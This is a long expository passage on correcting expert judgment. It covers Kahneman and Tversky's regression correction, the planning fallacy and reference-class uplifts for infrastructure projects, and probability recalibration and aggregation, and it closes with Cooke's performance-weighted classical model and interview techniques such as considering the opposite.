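The fourth step, estimating predictability, is the hardest to get right. Kahneman and Tversky call their conversion to ρ a crude approximation. If impressions and sales both followed bell curves, picking the better seller 80% of the time would imply a ρ of about 0.81, and the corrected estimate would be about 10,500 copies. But experts may overrate their own foresight, because outcomes seem more predictable in hindsight and successful hunches are easy to remember. The analyst can check the expert's answer by asking them to compare the predictability of book sales with the known predictability of, for example, football scores or the temperature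 in two days' time.

### How wide the range should be

The same correlation shows how much narrower the range for one case should be than the range for its class:

width for the case = width for the class × √(1 − ρ²)

Suppose 90% of similar textbooks sell between 2,000 and 20,000 copies, a range 18,000 copies wide. If the publisher's forecasts have a correlation of 0.4 with sales, the 90% range for a particular book should be about 16,500 copies wide, only 8% narrower. Many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found this small a reduction hard to believe. Halving the range would require a correlation of about 0.87.

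The rule assumes bell curves and a good record of the class, so it is only approximate for lopsided quantities such as book sales, but it is still a useful check. An expert who says that sales are hard to predict but gives a range much narrower than the range for the class is probably overconfident. Kahneman and Tversky suggest choosing a range between the two.

### An internal and an external bias

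Kahneman and Tversky's study of the Israeli army's officer selection board shows why forecasts that match impressions have an internal bias. After several days of tests, experienced assessors predicted the final grades that more than 200 successful candidates would get at officer school. The assessors knew of research showing that their predictions correlated with results at only 0.2 to 0.4. But they predicted the two highest grades exactly as often as candidates went on to earn them, which would make sense only if their predictions were nearly perfect. Their forecasts contradicted what they knew about how predictable the grades were, and an analyst could have noticed this before any candidate graduated.

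These forecasts also have an external bias. If the correlation between the editor's forecasts and actual sales is 0.6, books with a forecast of 12,000 copies will sell 8,800 on average, and books with a forecast of 1,000 will sell 2,200. These errors are in opposite directions, so the editor's average forecast over all books may be exactly right. The bias appears only when the analyst separates the high forecasts from the low ones.

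The table shows the average squared error for three ways of forecasting, assuming the matched forecasts vary as much as the outcomes and have the right average. A forecaster who gave the class average every time would have an error of 1.

| Correlation | Class average every time | Forecast matched to the impression | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
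| 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

When the correlation is below 0.5, matched forecasts are less accurate than forecasts that ignore the expert. By this calculation, the selection board would have made smaller errors by predicting the average grade for every candidate.

The correction doesn't help when only the ranking of the forecasts matters, because moving every forecast towards the same average by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged. *Coherence and correspondence in the psychological analysis of numerical predictions* (Ganzach, 2009) points out that selecting candidates requires only a correct ranking, while in forecasting share prices the size of the errors also matters. A publisher who can print only ten books would choose the same ten with or without the correction, but would order fewer copies of any book whose original forecast was above average.

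### Objections to the correction

Experts may object that they have already allowed for uncertainty. If they have, the correction would allow for it twice. The analyst can check by asking what share of manuscripts would have impressed the expert more, and what share of books sell more than the expert's estimate. If both answers are 5%, the expert has matched the estimate to the impression without allowing for uncertainty. If the answers are 5% and 20%, the expert has already made some allowance, and the full correction would go too far.

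Another objection is that corrected forecasts hardly ever predict an exceptional success. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly identifying many others. They think the harm from these errors outweighs the benefit in most situations. A publisher of novels might disagree if one best-seller pays for many failures, but it could take this into account when deciding what to print and leave the forecast unchanged.

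People also find the correction hard to accept because it looks biased in hindsight. With a correlation of 0.6, books with a corrected forecast of 8,800 copies sell 8,800 on average, but the average corrected forecast for books that sold 12,000 is only 6,880. Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *On the Study of Statistical Intuitions*, suggest that this conflicts with a feeling that prediction should work equally well in both directions, from forecast to sales and from sales to forecast. People also expect a good method to allow for perfect accuracy, and a systematic effect to have a cause. For example, if a player does worse after an excellent game, observers blame overconfidence, although chance alone would produce the same pattern.

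For this reason, Kahneman and Tversky doubted that people learn about regression from everyday life. Ganzach's experiments were more encouraging. Participants made many predictions and learned the result of each one, so they got more frequent feedback than most experts do. When the presentation of the information encouraged matching, their predictions were too extreme at first but became more moderate with practice.

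### Choosing the reference class

A book belongs to many classes, including books by the same author, books on the same topic, and hardcover novels in general. A broad class provides plenty of data, but its members may have little in common with the book. The author's earlier books are a natural comparison, but there may be only a few, and the new book's sales could easily fall outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky think books on the same topic may be the best compromise.

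The choice of reference class can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose books on the topic sell 4,000 copies on average and the author's earlier books averaged 9,000. With ρ kept at 0.6, the corrected estimate is 8,800 using books on the topic and 10,800 using the author's earlier books. The correlation should also change with the class, because differences among very similar books are usually harder to predict.

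Some quantities, such as the cost of developing a new kind of product, seem to have no reference class. Kahneman and Tversky suggest instead forecasting the percentage by which such a project will exceed its budget. The costs of an aircraft and a computer program are hard to compare, but both projects may go over budget for similar reasons.

When no past cases exist, the expert can estimate what the record would look like. In one example, an expert in the 1970s has to forecast England's share of the world market for a new kind of urban transport in 2000. The expert could start with England's shares of the markets for various existing technologies, adjust them for the long-term trend, and then consider how transport might differ.

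### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky stressed that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Later research has mostly tested the outside view on a related problem they named the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost despite knowing that similar projects have overrun.

People who take the inside view forecast a project from its own plan, which can lead them to underestimate how long it will take. The plan describes how the work will go if nothing goes wrong, and each possible problem seems unlikely. But if ten independent problems each have a 10% chance of delaying a building, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. People can't foresee every problem, but the record of similar buildings includes the delays caused by problems that nobody expected.

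*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports a study in which 37 students predicted when they would submit their final-year theses. Those who finished before the study ended had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only about 30% of the students met their own prediction. When asked how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it could, the students predicted 48.6 days on average, and fewer than half finished within their own worst-case estimate.

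The predictions were still informative, since their correlation with the actual times was 0.77. The students' main error was that they were too optimistic on average, and the five-step formula corrects only a small part of this error because it assumes that predictions are right on average. For a student who predicted 33.9 days, the formula gives 55.5 + 0.77 × (33.9 − 55.5), or about 39 days, although such students took about 55.5 days on average.

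Forecasting the overrun solves the problem. On average, the students finished 21.6 days later than they predicted. If nobody can tell which students will overrun most, the best correction is to add 21.6 days to every prediction.

People often know about their past overruns but don't use that knowledge. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two-thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. They tended to blame temporary causes outside their control, which let them treat the past as irrelevant. The bias disappeared when experimenters instructed students to connect their past experience with their current prediction.

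In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) also found, in two studies with 322 people, that those who knew they usually finished late were no less optimistic in their predictions than the others. In four more studies, with 1,425 people, Friesdorf asked participants to recall how long relevant past projects had taken and to use this to make a prediction. Their predictions were less optimistically biased in three of the four studies.

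### Uplifts for large projects

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg applied the outside view to public works in a method called reference-class forecasting. The analyst collects similar finished projects, calculates how far each one exceeded its original estimate, and uses the results to choose a percentage to add to the new estimate, called an uplift. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the example of a railway with an initial estimate of £4 billion. The planners should add 40%, or £1.6 billion, to have an even chance of staying within budget, and about £2.7 billion to reduce the risk of an overrun to 10%.

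*Planning for the planning fallacy* calls this a simplification of Kahneman's method. The analyst doesn't ask how the new project differs from the others. In terms of the five steps, this means treating the size of each project's overrun as unpredictable. The method also replaces the planners' range with the spread of past overruns.

Many planners use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for each cost to produce a range of possible totals. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) argues that this is still an inside view, because the planners supply the list of costs and risks. A problem they leave out will not affect any simulated total.

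Reference-class forecasting has been the standard way to adjust British transport estimates since 2004, according to the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. Park, in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, notes that the method has not been widely adopted in the United States. Park compared 107 projects in the two countries and found that the British forecasts were more accurate than American ones made with Monte Carlo simulation. However, the projects may differ in other ways.

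*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found generally favourable but mixed results. Uplifts improved early cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey, but statistical models did better once detailed designs were available. In a study of 23 construction projects, reference-class forecasting was more accurate than Monte Carlo simulation and a method based on progress so far. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no pressing need for it, perhaps because the existing forecasts were already good. Most of the evidence comes from applying the method to completed projects, and very little comes from outside engineering.

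In the newest comparison, Sing, Kazeem and colleagues (2026), in *Synergies Strategies for Cost Contingency*, studied 33 finished projects in Hong Kong worth more than HK$36 billion. They compared reference-class forecasting with a method that estimates the cost of each identified risk:

| Method | Average percentage error |
|---|---|
| Reference class, budget with a 70% chance of being enough | −1.25% |
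| Reference class, budget with an 80% chance of being enough | −7.53% |
| Analysis of individual risks | −17.16% |

Errors in opposite directions cancel in these averages, so the averages measure bias better than accuracy on individual projects. Reference-class forecasting was closer to the true cost than risk analysis for only 18 of the 33 projects. If the two methods were equally good, it would be closer on at least that many about 36% of the time. It did best on civil and road works, while risk analysis did better on drainage. An average error also can't show whether the budgets were well calibrated. To test that, an analyst would have to check whether about 20% of projects exceeded the budget that was meant to have an 80% chance of being enough.

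### Criticisms of reference-class forecasting

Applying a single uplift to a whole class of projects can correct the bias they share, but it doesn't show which ones will overrun. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Uplifts would have led the bank to reject some projects that lost money but also some worth building, and the overall economic results would not have improved.

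A narrower class might help distinguish between projects. A study of 52 projects found that forecasts became more accurate when the past projects had more in common with the new one, but less reliable because fewer projects qualified. Other researchers give more weight to the most similar projects, or combine the class record with a forecast based on the project's details, which is closer to Kahneman and Tversky's original procedure. These methods did better than a plain reference class in several studies, but most were small or used simulated data.

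The record may also omit the worst possible outcomes. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) argues that the outside view is usually more realistic, but acknowledges that it may fail to predict an outcome more extreme than anything in the past.

Peter Love and colleagues doubt that optimism is the main cause of overruns. They blame complexity, uncertainty and ordinary error, and point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. An uplift can still correct the forecast whatever caused past overruns, as long as the same causes continue. But the uplift may itself raise costs, because managers who know there is extra money in the budget may spend it on additions to the project.

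Sponsors can also adapt to the method. A low estimate submitted to win approval is a reporting error, and an uplift based on past projects corrects for the usual amount of it. But a sponsor who expects a 40% uplift and wants a final figure of about £4 billion can submit an estimate of £2.9 billion. The project's larger overrun will then enter the record, increasing the uplift for later projects and giving their sponsors a reason to submit even lower estimates. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, followed a multibillion-kroner Danish project and concluded that reference-class forecasting did not make its estimates more accurate, because people with an interest in the outcome still shaped the figures. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend that one team make the initial estimate and an independent team check its assumptions and apply the uplift.

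## Adjusting and weighting experts by their past accuracy

An uplift corrects a forecast using the record of similar projects, regardless of who made the estimates. An analyst with a record of one expert's past forecasts can instead correct for that expert's particular errors. The analyst can either adjust the expert's numbers after the interview or leave them unchanged and give more weight to experts with better records.

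### Recalibrating a probability

The simplest adjustment multiplies the log-odds of each stated probability by a fixed number, the slope:

recalibrated log-odds = slope × stated log-odds

An overconfident expert needs a slope below 1, which moves every probability towards 0.5, and an underconfident expert needs a slope above 1. A slope of 0.5 halves the log-odds of a stated 0.9 from 2.20 to 1.10, which gives a probability of 0.75, and it reduces a stated 0.99 to 0.91.

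The analyst estimates the slope from past forecasts, usually with logistic regression, which finds the slope that makes the actual outcomes most probable. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) gives a formula for the case where the expert's log-odds follow normal distributions with the same variance before events that happen and before events that don't. The slope is then the difference between the two averages divided by that variance. If a forecaster's log-odds average +1 before wet days and −1 before dry ones, with a standard deviation of 2, the slope is 2 / 4, or 0.5.

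Moving probabilities towards 0.5 makes little sense for rare events. Kahn's version moves them towards the base rate instead:

recalibrated log-odds = base-rate log-odds + slope × (stated log-odds − base-rate log-odds)

Suppose an event happens 10% of the time, and an expert with a slope of 0.5 gives it a probability of 0.5. The simple formula leaves that probability unchanged, but Kahn's formula lowers it to 0.25. Kahn also subtracts a constant for experts whose probabilities are always too high, such as forecasters who overstate the chance of rain.

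Recalibration needs a reasonably long record. A slope fitted to a dozen forecasts may reflect luck more than bias.

### Widening a range

The same idea applies to ranges that are too narrow. In 2002 Robert Clemen and Kenneth Lichtendahl proposed a Bayesian model that compares an expert's past ranges with the true values to estimate how much to widen new ones. A Bayesian model starts with an initial estimate and revises it as evidence comes in, which is useful because most experts have short records.

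For example, suppose other experts' ranges usually need to be widened by a factor of 2, while this expert's few past answers suggest a factor of 1.4. If the analyst considers the two sources equally informative, a reasonable compromise is the geometric mean of the two factors, about 1.7. A range of 100 to 200 then becomes roughly 65 to 235. As the expert answers more questions, the estimated factor depends more on their own record.

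Some ranges need more widening on one side than the other. When combining experts' ranges, Wilson and colleagues model the distances from the median to the lower and upper ends separately, so the combined range can be lopsided.

### Why averages are too timid

Individual experts are often overconfident, but the average of their probabilities can be too close to 0.5. Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for this in 2014.

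Random error near the ends of the scale is one reason the average of a group's stated probabilities can be too close to 0.5. Someone who believes 0.9 can err downwards by much more than upwards. Suppose everyone in a group believes 0.9, but half state log-odds that are 2 too high and half state log-odds that are 2 too low. The stated probabilities are then 0.99 and 0.55, which average 0.77. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.9.

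The other reason is that each person has only part of the group's information. Suppose five experts start from a 50% chance of rain, and each then sees a different, independent clue that raises it to 70%. Each expert is right to say 70%, and the average of their forecasts is also 70%. But someone who saw all five clues would raise the odds of 7 to 3 to the fifth power and reach a probability of about 99%.

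The remedy is to recalibrate the average with a slope above 1. Ville Satopää and colleagues average the experts' log-odds and then multiply by such a number. How large it should be depends on how much the experts' information overlaps. Kahn's formula for calibrated, equally good experts is:

slope for the average log-odds = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

N is the number of experts, and the correlation is between their errors. The table shows what the analyst should conclude when every expert says 0.7:

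| Correlation | Five experts | Any number of experts, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the experts are also overconfident, the analyst multiplies this slope by the slope for an individual. With five experts and a correlation of 0.5, individual slopes of 0.8 give a combined slope of 1.33, so the average should move outwards, whereas individual slopes of 0.5 give 0.83, so it should move inwards. Pushing every average outwards by the same amount would therefore be a mistake.

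Kahn tested these methods on simulated forecasts from ten experts. Plain averages did clearly worse than Kahn's method when the correlation between experts was 0 or 0.2, but about as well when it was 0.5. Treating correlated experts as independent did worse, and its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts increased.

### When recalibration breaks coherence

Recalibration keeps the probabilities of an event and its opposite consistent. With a slope of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. But when there are more than two outcomes, correcting external bias can make the probabilities internally inconsistent. If an expert gives three candidates 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the analyst recalibrates each probability separately with the same slope, the results sum to 1.22 instead of 1.

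| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Recalibrated separately | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.22 |
| Moved to the nearest coherent set | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Recalibrated together | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The method in the third row removes the conflict afterwards by subtracting the same amount from each probability. The method in the last row avoids it by using log-odds between pairs of outcomes, as Kahn does. The expert thinks the first candidate is three times as likely to win as the second. Halving the log-odds replaces this ratio with its square root, 1.73, and the three probabilities then follow from the ratios.

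One drawback of recalibrating the outcomes together is that the result depends on how the analyst divides them up. If the analyst had asked only whether the first candidate would win, the 0.6 would have become 0.55 instead of 0.46. This is because the method pulls probabilities towards an equal split, much as people's own answers do. Moving them towards base rates instead reduces this dependence. If such candidates win 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, the first candidate gets 0.55 whether the analyst uses two categories or three. The results match exactly here because the expert gives the other two candidates probabilities in the same proportion as their base rates. Otherwise, some dependence on the categories remains.

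Recalibration can also make conditional probabilities conflict with joint ones. A meteorologist might coherently give 0.4 to rain on Monday, 0.8 to rain on Tuesday if Monday is wet, and 0.32 to rain on both days. Recalibrating each with a slope of 0.5 gives 0.45, 0.67 and 0.41, but the probability of rain on both days should then be 0.45 × 0.67, or 0.30. The analyst can prevent this by recalibrating only the four combinations of wet and dry days, as one set, and calculating the other probabilities from them.

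### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the "classical model", which leaves experts' answers as they are but changes how much each expert counts. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, volcanoes, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets. Unlike coherence weighting, it requires questions with known answers.

The analyst asks each expert **seed questions**, which are about quantities in the expert's field whose true values the analyst knows, or will soon learn, but the expert doesn't. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness, in which experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200). Most studies use about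 ten seed questions. Experts usually state their 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 fractiles for both the seed questions and the target questions, which are the ones the decision maker cares about.

**The calibration score.** The three fractiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The analyst compares these shares, p, with the shares s that the intervals actually contain, over N seed questions:

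mismatch = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s / p) over the four intervals

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, show at least as large a mismatch between stated probabilities and actual outcomes as the expert being scored. A higher score means that the expert's record fits their stated probabilities better.

The **information score** measures how narrow an expert's ranges are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' answers and the truth, and extends it by 10% at each end. The expert's fractiles divide this interval into ranges. If a range has probability p and covers a share r of the interval's width, it adds p × ln(p / r) to the question's total. The score is the average of these totals over all the questions. Halving the width of a range roughly doubles the score.

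**The weight.** An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Here are three hypothetical experts who answered ten seed questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | True values in the four intervals | Calibration score | Typical 90% range | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 20 to 80 | 0.23 | 51.7% |
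| Farid | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 30 to 70 | 0.55 | 47.7% |
| Greta | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 40 to 60 | 1.15 | 0.6% |

Greta gives the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fall outside them. Her calibration score is hundreds of times lower than Elena's, and her high information score can't make up for that. Farid is less well calibrated than Elena but gets nearly the same weight because his ranges are narrower. In general, information matters mainly when experts are about equally well calibrated.

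Experts with calibration scores below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains that the cutoff is needed so that, in the long run, experts can expect their best score only if they state what they believe. The analyst could instead search directly for the weights that give the best combined score, but Cooke reports that these weights often don't reflect how well each expert did. Cooke also wants to discourage experts from tilting their answers to get a particular result.

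Finally, the analyst combines the experts' whole probability distributions, which keeps each expert's range as a possibility. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging only the ends of the ranges would give 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely.

### The record against equal weights

The natural baseline for performance weights is to give every expert the same weight. The two methods can rarely be compared on the target questions, because the answers usually won't be known soon. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) therefore compared them on seed questions from 33 professional studies. Performance weights had the better combined score in 32 of the studies, but this is weak evidence for them because the same questions had determined the weights.

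Cross-validation is a fairer test. Colson and Cooke calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. With 40 older studies included, they did better in 54 of 73. Cooke and colleagues later extended the set of recent studies to 49, with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

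Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower ranges, and its calibration was slightly worse. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Equal weighting already removes much of the overconfidence, because mixing the forecasts of experts who disagree produces a wide range.

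Performance weighting also improved single best guesses. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times as large. Most of this gain came from combining whole distributions rather than medians alone, because the median of the equally weighted combination had errors only about 13% larger than the median of the performance-weighted one.

In a study of surgical procedures, weighting experts by performance did worse than weighting them equally, no matter how many seed questions the analysts used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke found that the success of performance weighting depended mainly on whether the panel had at least one well-calibrated expert, and hardly at all on the number of experts or seed questions.

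The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and the weights of seven of them ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

### Clemen's criticism

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether performance weights improve forecasts on questions not used to set them, and whether experts have an incentive to answer each question honestly. To test the weights, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least that many about 21% of the time.

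Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that this test is biased against performance weights. Removing a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly, and the test then scores the combined forecast on that question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who give heads a probability of 0.8 and 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the forecast for the missing tail falls to 0.32. Over ten tosses, this makes the actual results about 100 times less likely than under a forecast of 0.5.

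The objection is sound, but it doesn't explain the whole loss. If the analyst used the same lopsided weights to forecast ten new tosses and five came up heads, those results would still be only half as likely as under a forecast of 0.5. A single question can shift the weights a great deal, though Clemen's test exaggerates this weakness.

Cooke's own test used 13 studies, each with at least 16 seed questions. Weights based on half of the questions predicted the other half better than equal weights did in 20 of 26 comparisons. Each study provides two of these comparisons, with the same experts, so the 26 comparisons are weaker evidence than 26 separate studies would be.

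The classical model can reward dishonest answers because it scores an expert's whole set of answers together. An expert could improve their calibration score by giving an absurd range for one question to offset others that are too wide. Cooke's defence is that scoring each answer separately can favour a badly calibrated expert. In his example, two experts forecast rain on 1,000 days, each using ten probabilities from 5% to 95% equally often. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second expert gets the better quadratic score, a version of the Brier score.

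But most listeners would be right to prefer the second expert, because anyone who knew this expert's record could change every forecast to 0 or 1 and never be wrong. So an analyst has to decide whether to weight experts by their calibration or their usefulness.

### Seeds that share a surprise

The calibration score also assumes that the seed questions are independent. Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that they often are not. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected worldwide surge could push most of the answers above the experts' ranges at once, which would give even a well-calibrated expert a very low score.

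Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three such studies were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones, though the figures depend on assumptions about how the questions are related. Across 45 published studies, 75% of 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. If the seed questions were equivalent to half as many independent ones, that share would fall to about 53%. Most experts would still look poorly calibrated, but the usual score would exaggerate the problem.

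In Calleo's simulations, correcting the scores did not improve the weights. The usual scores worked about as well or slightly better, because they punish every expert too harshly but still punish the worst most. The cutoff mattered more. Without an optimised cutoff, the weights reduced forecast errors by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Adding one put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and removed most or all of that gain. This suggests leaving the cutoff out when the panel is small and the seeds are few, although doing so gives up the long-run incentive for honesty.

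### What has to carry over

Recalibration and weighting both assume that people will stay biased in the same way. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubt that analysts can measure stable differences between experts well enough to base weights on them. A reply to them, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objects that they ignored extensive public data on how experts perform.

Cooke and colleagues later used those data to test whether luck could explain the differences. In each study, they shuffled the panel members' answers to each seed question 1,000 times. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have been in the top 5% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. They estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies. Related seed questions may account for part of the result,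 because an expert who misjudges one year's violence will do badly on every question about that year.

Evidence from forecasts made years apart is weaker. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues put the best forecasters from one year of a geopolitical tournament into a single group for the next year. This group was more accurate than the others every time, but never by a statistically significant margin. Weighting its members by performance helped slightly, but that gain could also have been due to chance.

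Seed questions also have to resemble the target questions. Good calibration can disappear when the task changes, as it did for weather forecasters, so an expert's record on last year's sales may be a poor guide to their judgment of a new technology. But the closest seed questions often ask about the same quantity in other places or years, and these are the most likely to be affected by the same unexpected events as the target. Wilson and colleagues add that suitable seed questions are hard to find and make the elicitation longer for everyone.

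Experts can anticipate a correction, just as project sponsors can anticipate an uplift. Suppose an expert believes 0.9 and knows that the analyst will apply a slope of 0.5 to the log-odds. The expert can state 0.988 so that the corrected figure is 0.9. If such events happen 75% of the time, the analyst will later find that the slope should be 0.25, and the expert will then have to state 0.9998. If an expert instead learns from their mistakes and becomes well calibrated, the old slope will make their forecasts overcautious.

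Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, notes that Bayesian methods usually treat the expert as an honest, non-strategic source of data. Economists who study self-interested experts are less hopeful. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's model, an expert who wants a different decision from the decision maker never reveals exactly what they know, and at best indicates a broad range. Repeated dealings can help if the decision maker can check each report afterwards, because the expert then has a reputation to protect. Seed questions offer less protection, since an expert with a stake in the decision can answer them honestly and distort only the answer to the target question.

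## Changing how the question is asked

Recalibration and weighting start from numbers the expert has already given. An analyst can also try to get better numbers by changing the interview. This requires no record of past forecasts, so it can help with experts whom nobody has tested.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt divide the biases an analyst meets in interviews into those that are easy to correct and those that are hard. The easy ones come from following a poor procedure, and experts usually correct them once they see the logic or answer a simpler set of questions. The hard ones tend to persist despite logic, simpler questions, training and tools. They include overconfidence, anchoring, giving too much weight to events that come easily to mind, and every bias caused by wanting a particular outcome.

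### Splitting the question

To prevent a conjunction error, the analyst asks the expert for the probability of rain on Monday and the probability of rain on Tuesday if Monday is wet, then multiplies the two to get the probability of rain on both days. For the cab accident, the analyst asks separately how common each colour of cab is and how reliable the witness is, then calculates the answer. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest a similar remedy when the probabilities of the parts of an event add up to more than the probability of the whole. The expert says how many times more likely one part is than another, and the analyst divides the probability of the whole among the parts in those proportions.

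These methods remove internal bias because the arithmetic makes the answers agree. They reduce external bias only if the simpler answers are accurate, and such calculations did not improve calibration in Wright and colleagues' 1988 experiment.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class the tendency to split probability equally over the listed categories as a bias that is hard to correct. They recommend that experts rank the categories and then compare them. For example, a publisher might judge one range of sales twice as likely as the next, and that range twice as likely as each of the remaining two. The four probabilities are then 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The publisher never has to spread 100% over a list, the task that seems to invite an equal split.

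### Reasons against one's own answer

People may be overconfident because they think mostly of evidence for the answer they favour. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested this with quiz questions such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In one experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten questions in the usual way, then ten more after writing down every reason they could find for and against each answer. In another experiment, 200 people chose an answer, wrote only one or two reasons, and then stated their confidence.

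The table compares each group's overconfidence and calibration penalty (from the Brier score) with its own results on ordinary questions.

| Reasons written | Overconfidence, ordinary questions | Overconfidence, with reasons | Calibration penalty, ordinary questions | Calibration penalty, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 points | 2.8 points | 0.022 | 0.005 |
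| One supporting the chosen answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One contradicting the chosen answer | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | 0.012 | 0.006 |

The full list of reasons had the largest effect, reducing overconfidence by 6.3 points. Only 2.3 points came from lower confidence. The other 4 came from more correct answers, an increase that could have been due to chance. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers to which people gave a probability of 0.9 or more.

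Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. This result also suggests that the full list did not work just by making people try harder. Koriat and colleagues conclude that only contradicting reasons helped, but their figures are less clear. The calibration penalty fell by 0.006 both for people who wrote one contradicting reason and for those who wrote one reason of each kind, though the fall was statistically clear only for the first group.

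The reasons people gave in the first experiment help to explain the results. Their confidence in an answer had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength they assigned to their first reason for it, but no correlation with the strength of their reasons against it or for the rejected answer. Even people who had written down the opposing evidence did not use it when judging how sure they were of a particular answer. The exercise seems to have made them less confident in general.

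These experiments also bear on whether overconfidence is an external bias or a reporting error. Nobody told the participants how well they were doing, so they had no chance to learn to use the probability scale better. Koriat and colleagues infer that at least part of overconfidence comes from how people weigh evidence, not only from how they turn a feeling of doubt into a number.

People asked for a contradicting reason do not always give one. Of the 66 people asked, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and the researchers had to leave them out of the main analysis. An analyst who uses this method should therefore read the reasons to check that they are contradicting ones.

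### Averaging one's own estimates

Considering the opposite can also produce a second estimate to average with the first. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) call this dialectical bootstrapping. The person assumes the first estimate is wrong, considers which assumptions might have been mistaken, and makes a new estimate on that basis.

Averaging two estimates helps most when their errors are in opposite directions. Suppose someone dates the Battle of Waterloo, fought in 1815, to 1790 and then to 1830. The average is 1810, which is closer than either estimate. If the second estimate is instead 1770, the average is 1780, which is worse than the first estimate. Considering the opposite is meant to make errors in opposite directions more common.

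Herzog and Hertwig tested the method by asking 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events (Bownds, 2009, *How to enhance the wisdom of one*). The British Psychological Society reports that, for students who considered the opposite, the average of their two estimates was 4.1% more accurate than the first, and that 72% of them benefited from averaging. For students who simply made a second estimate, averaging improved accuracy by only 0.3%.

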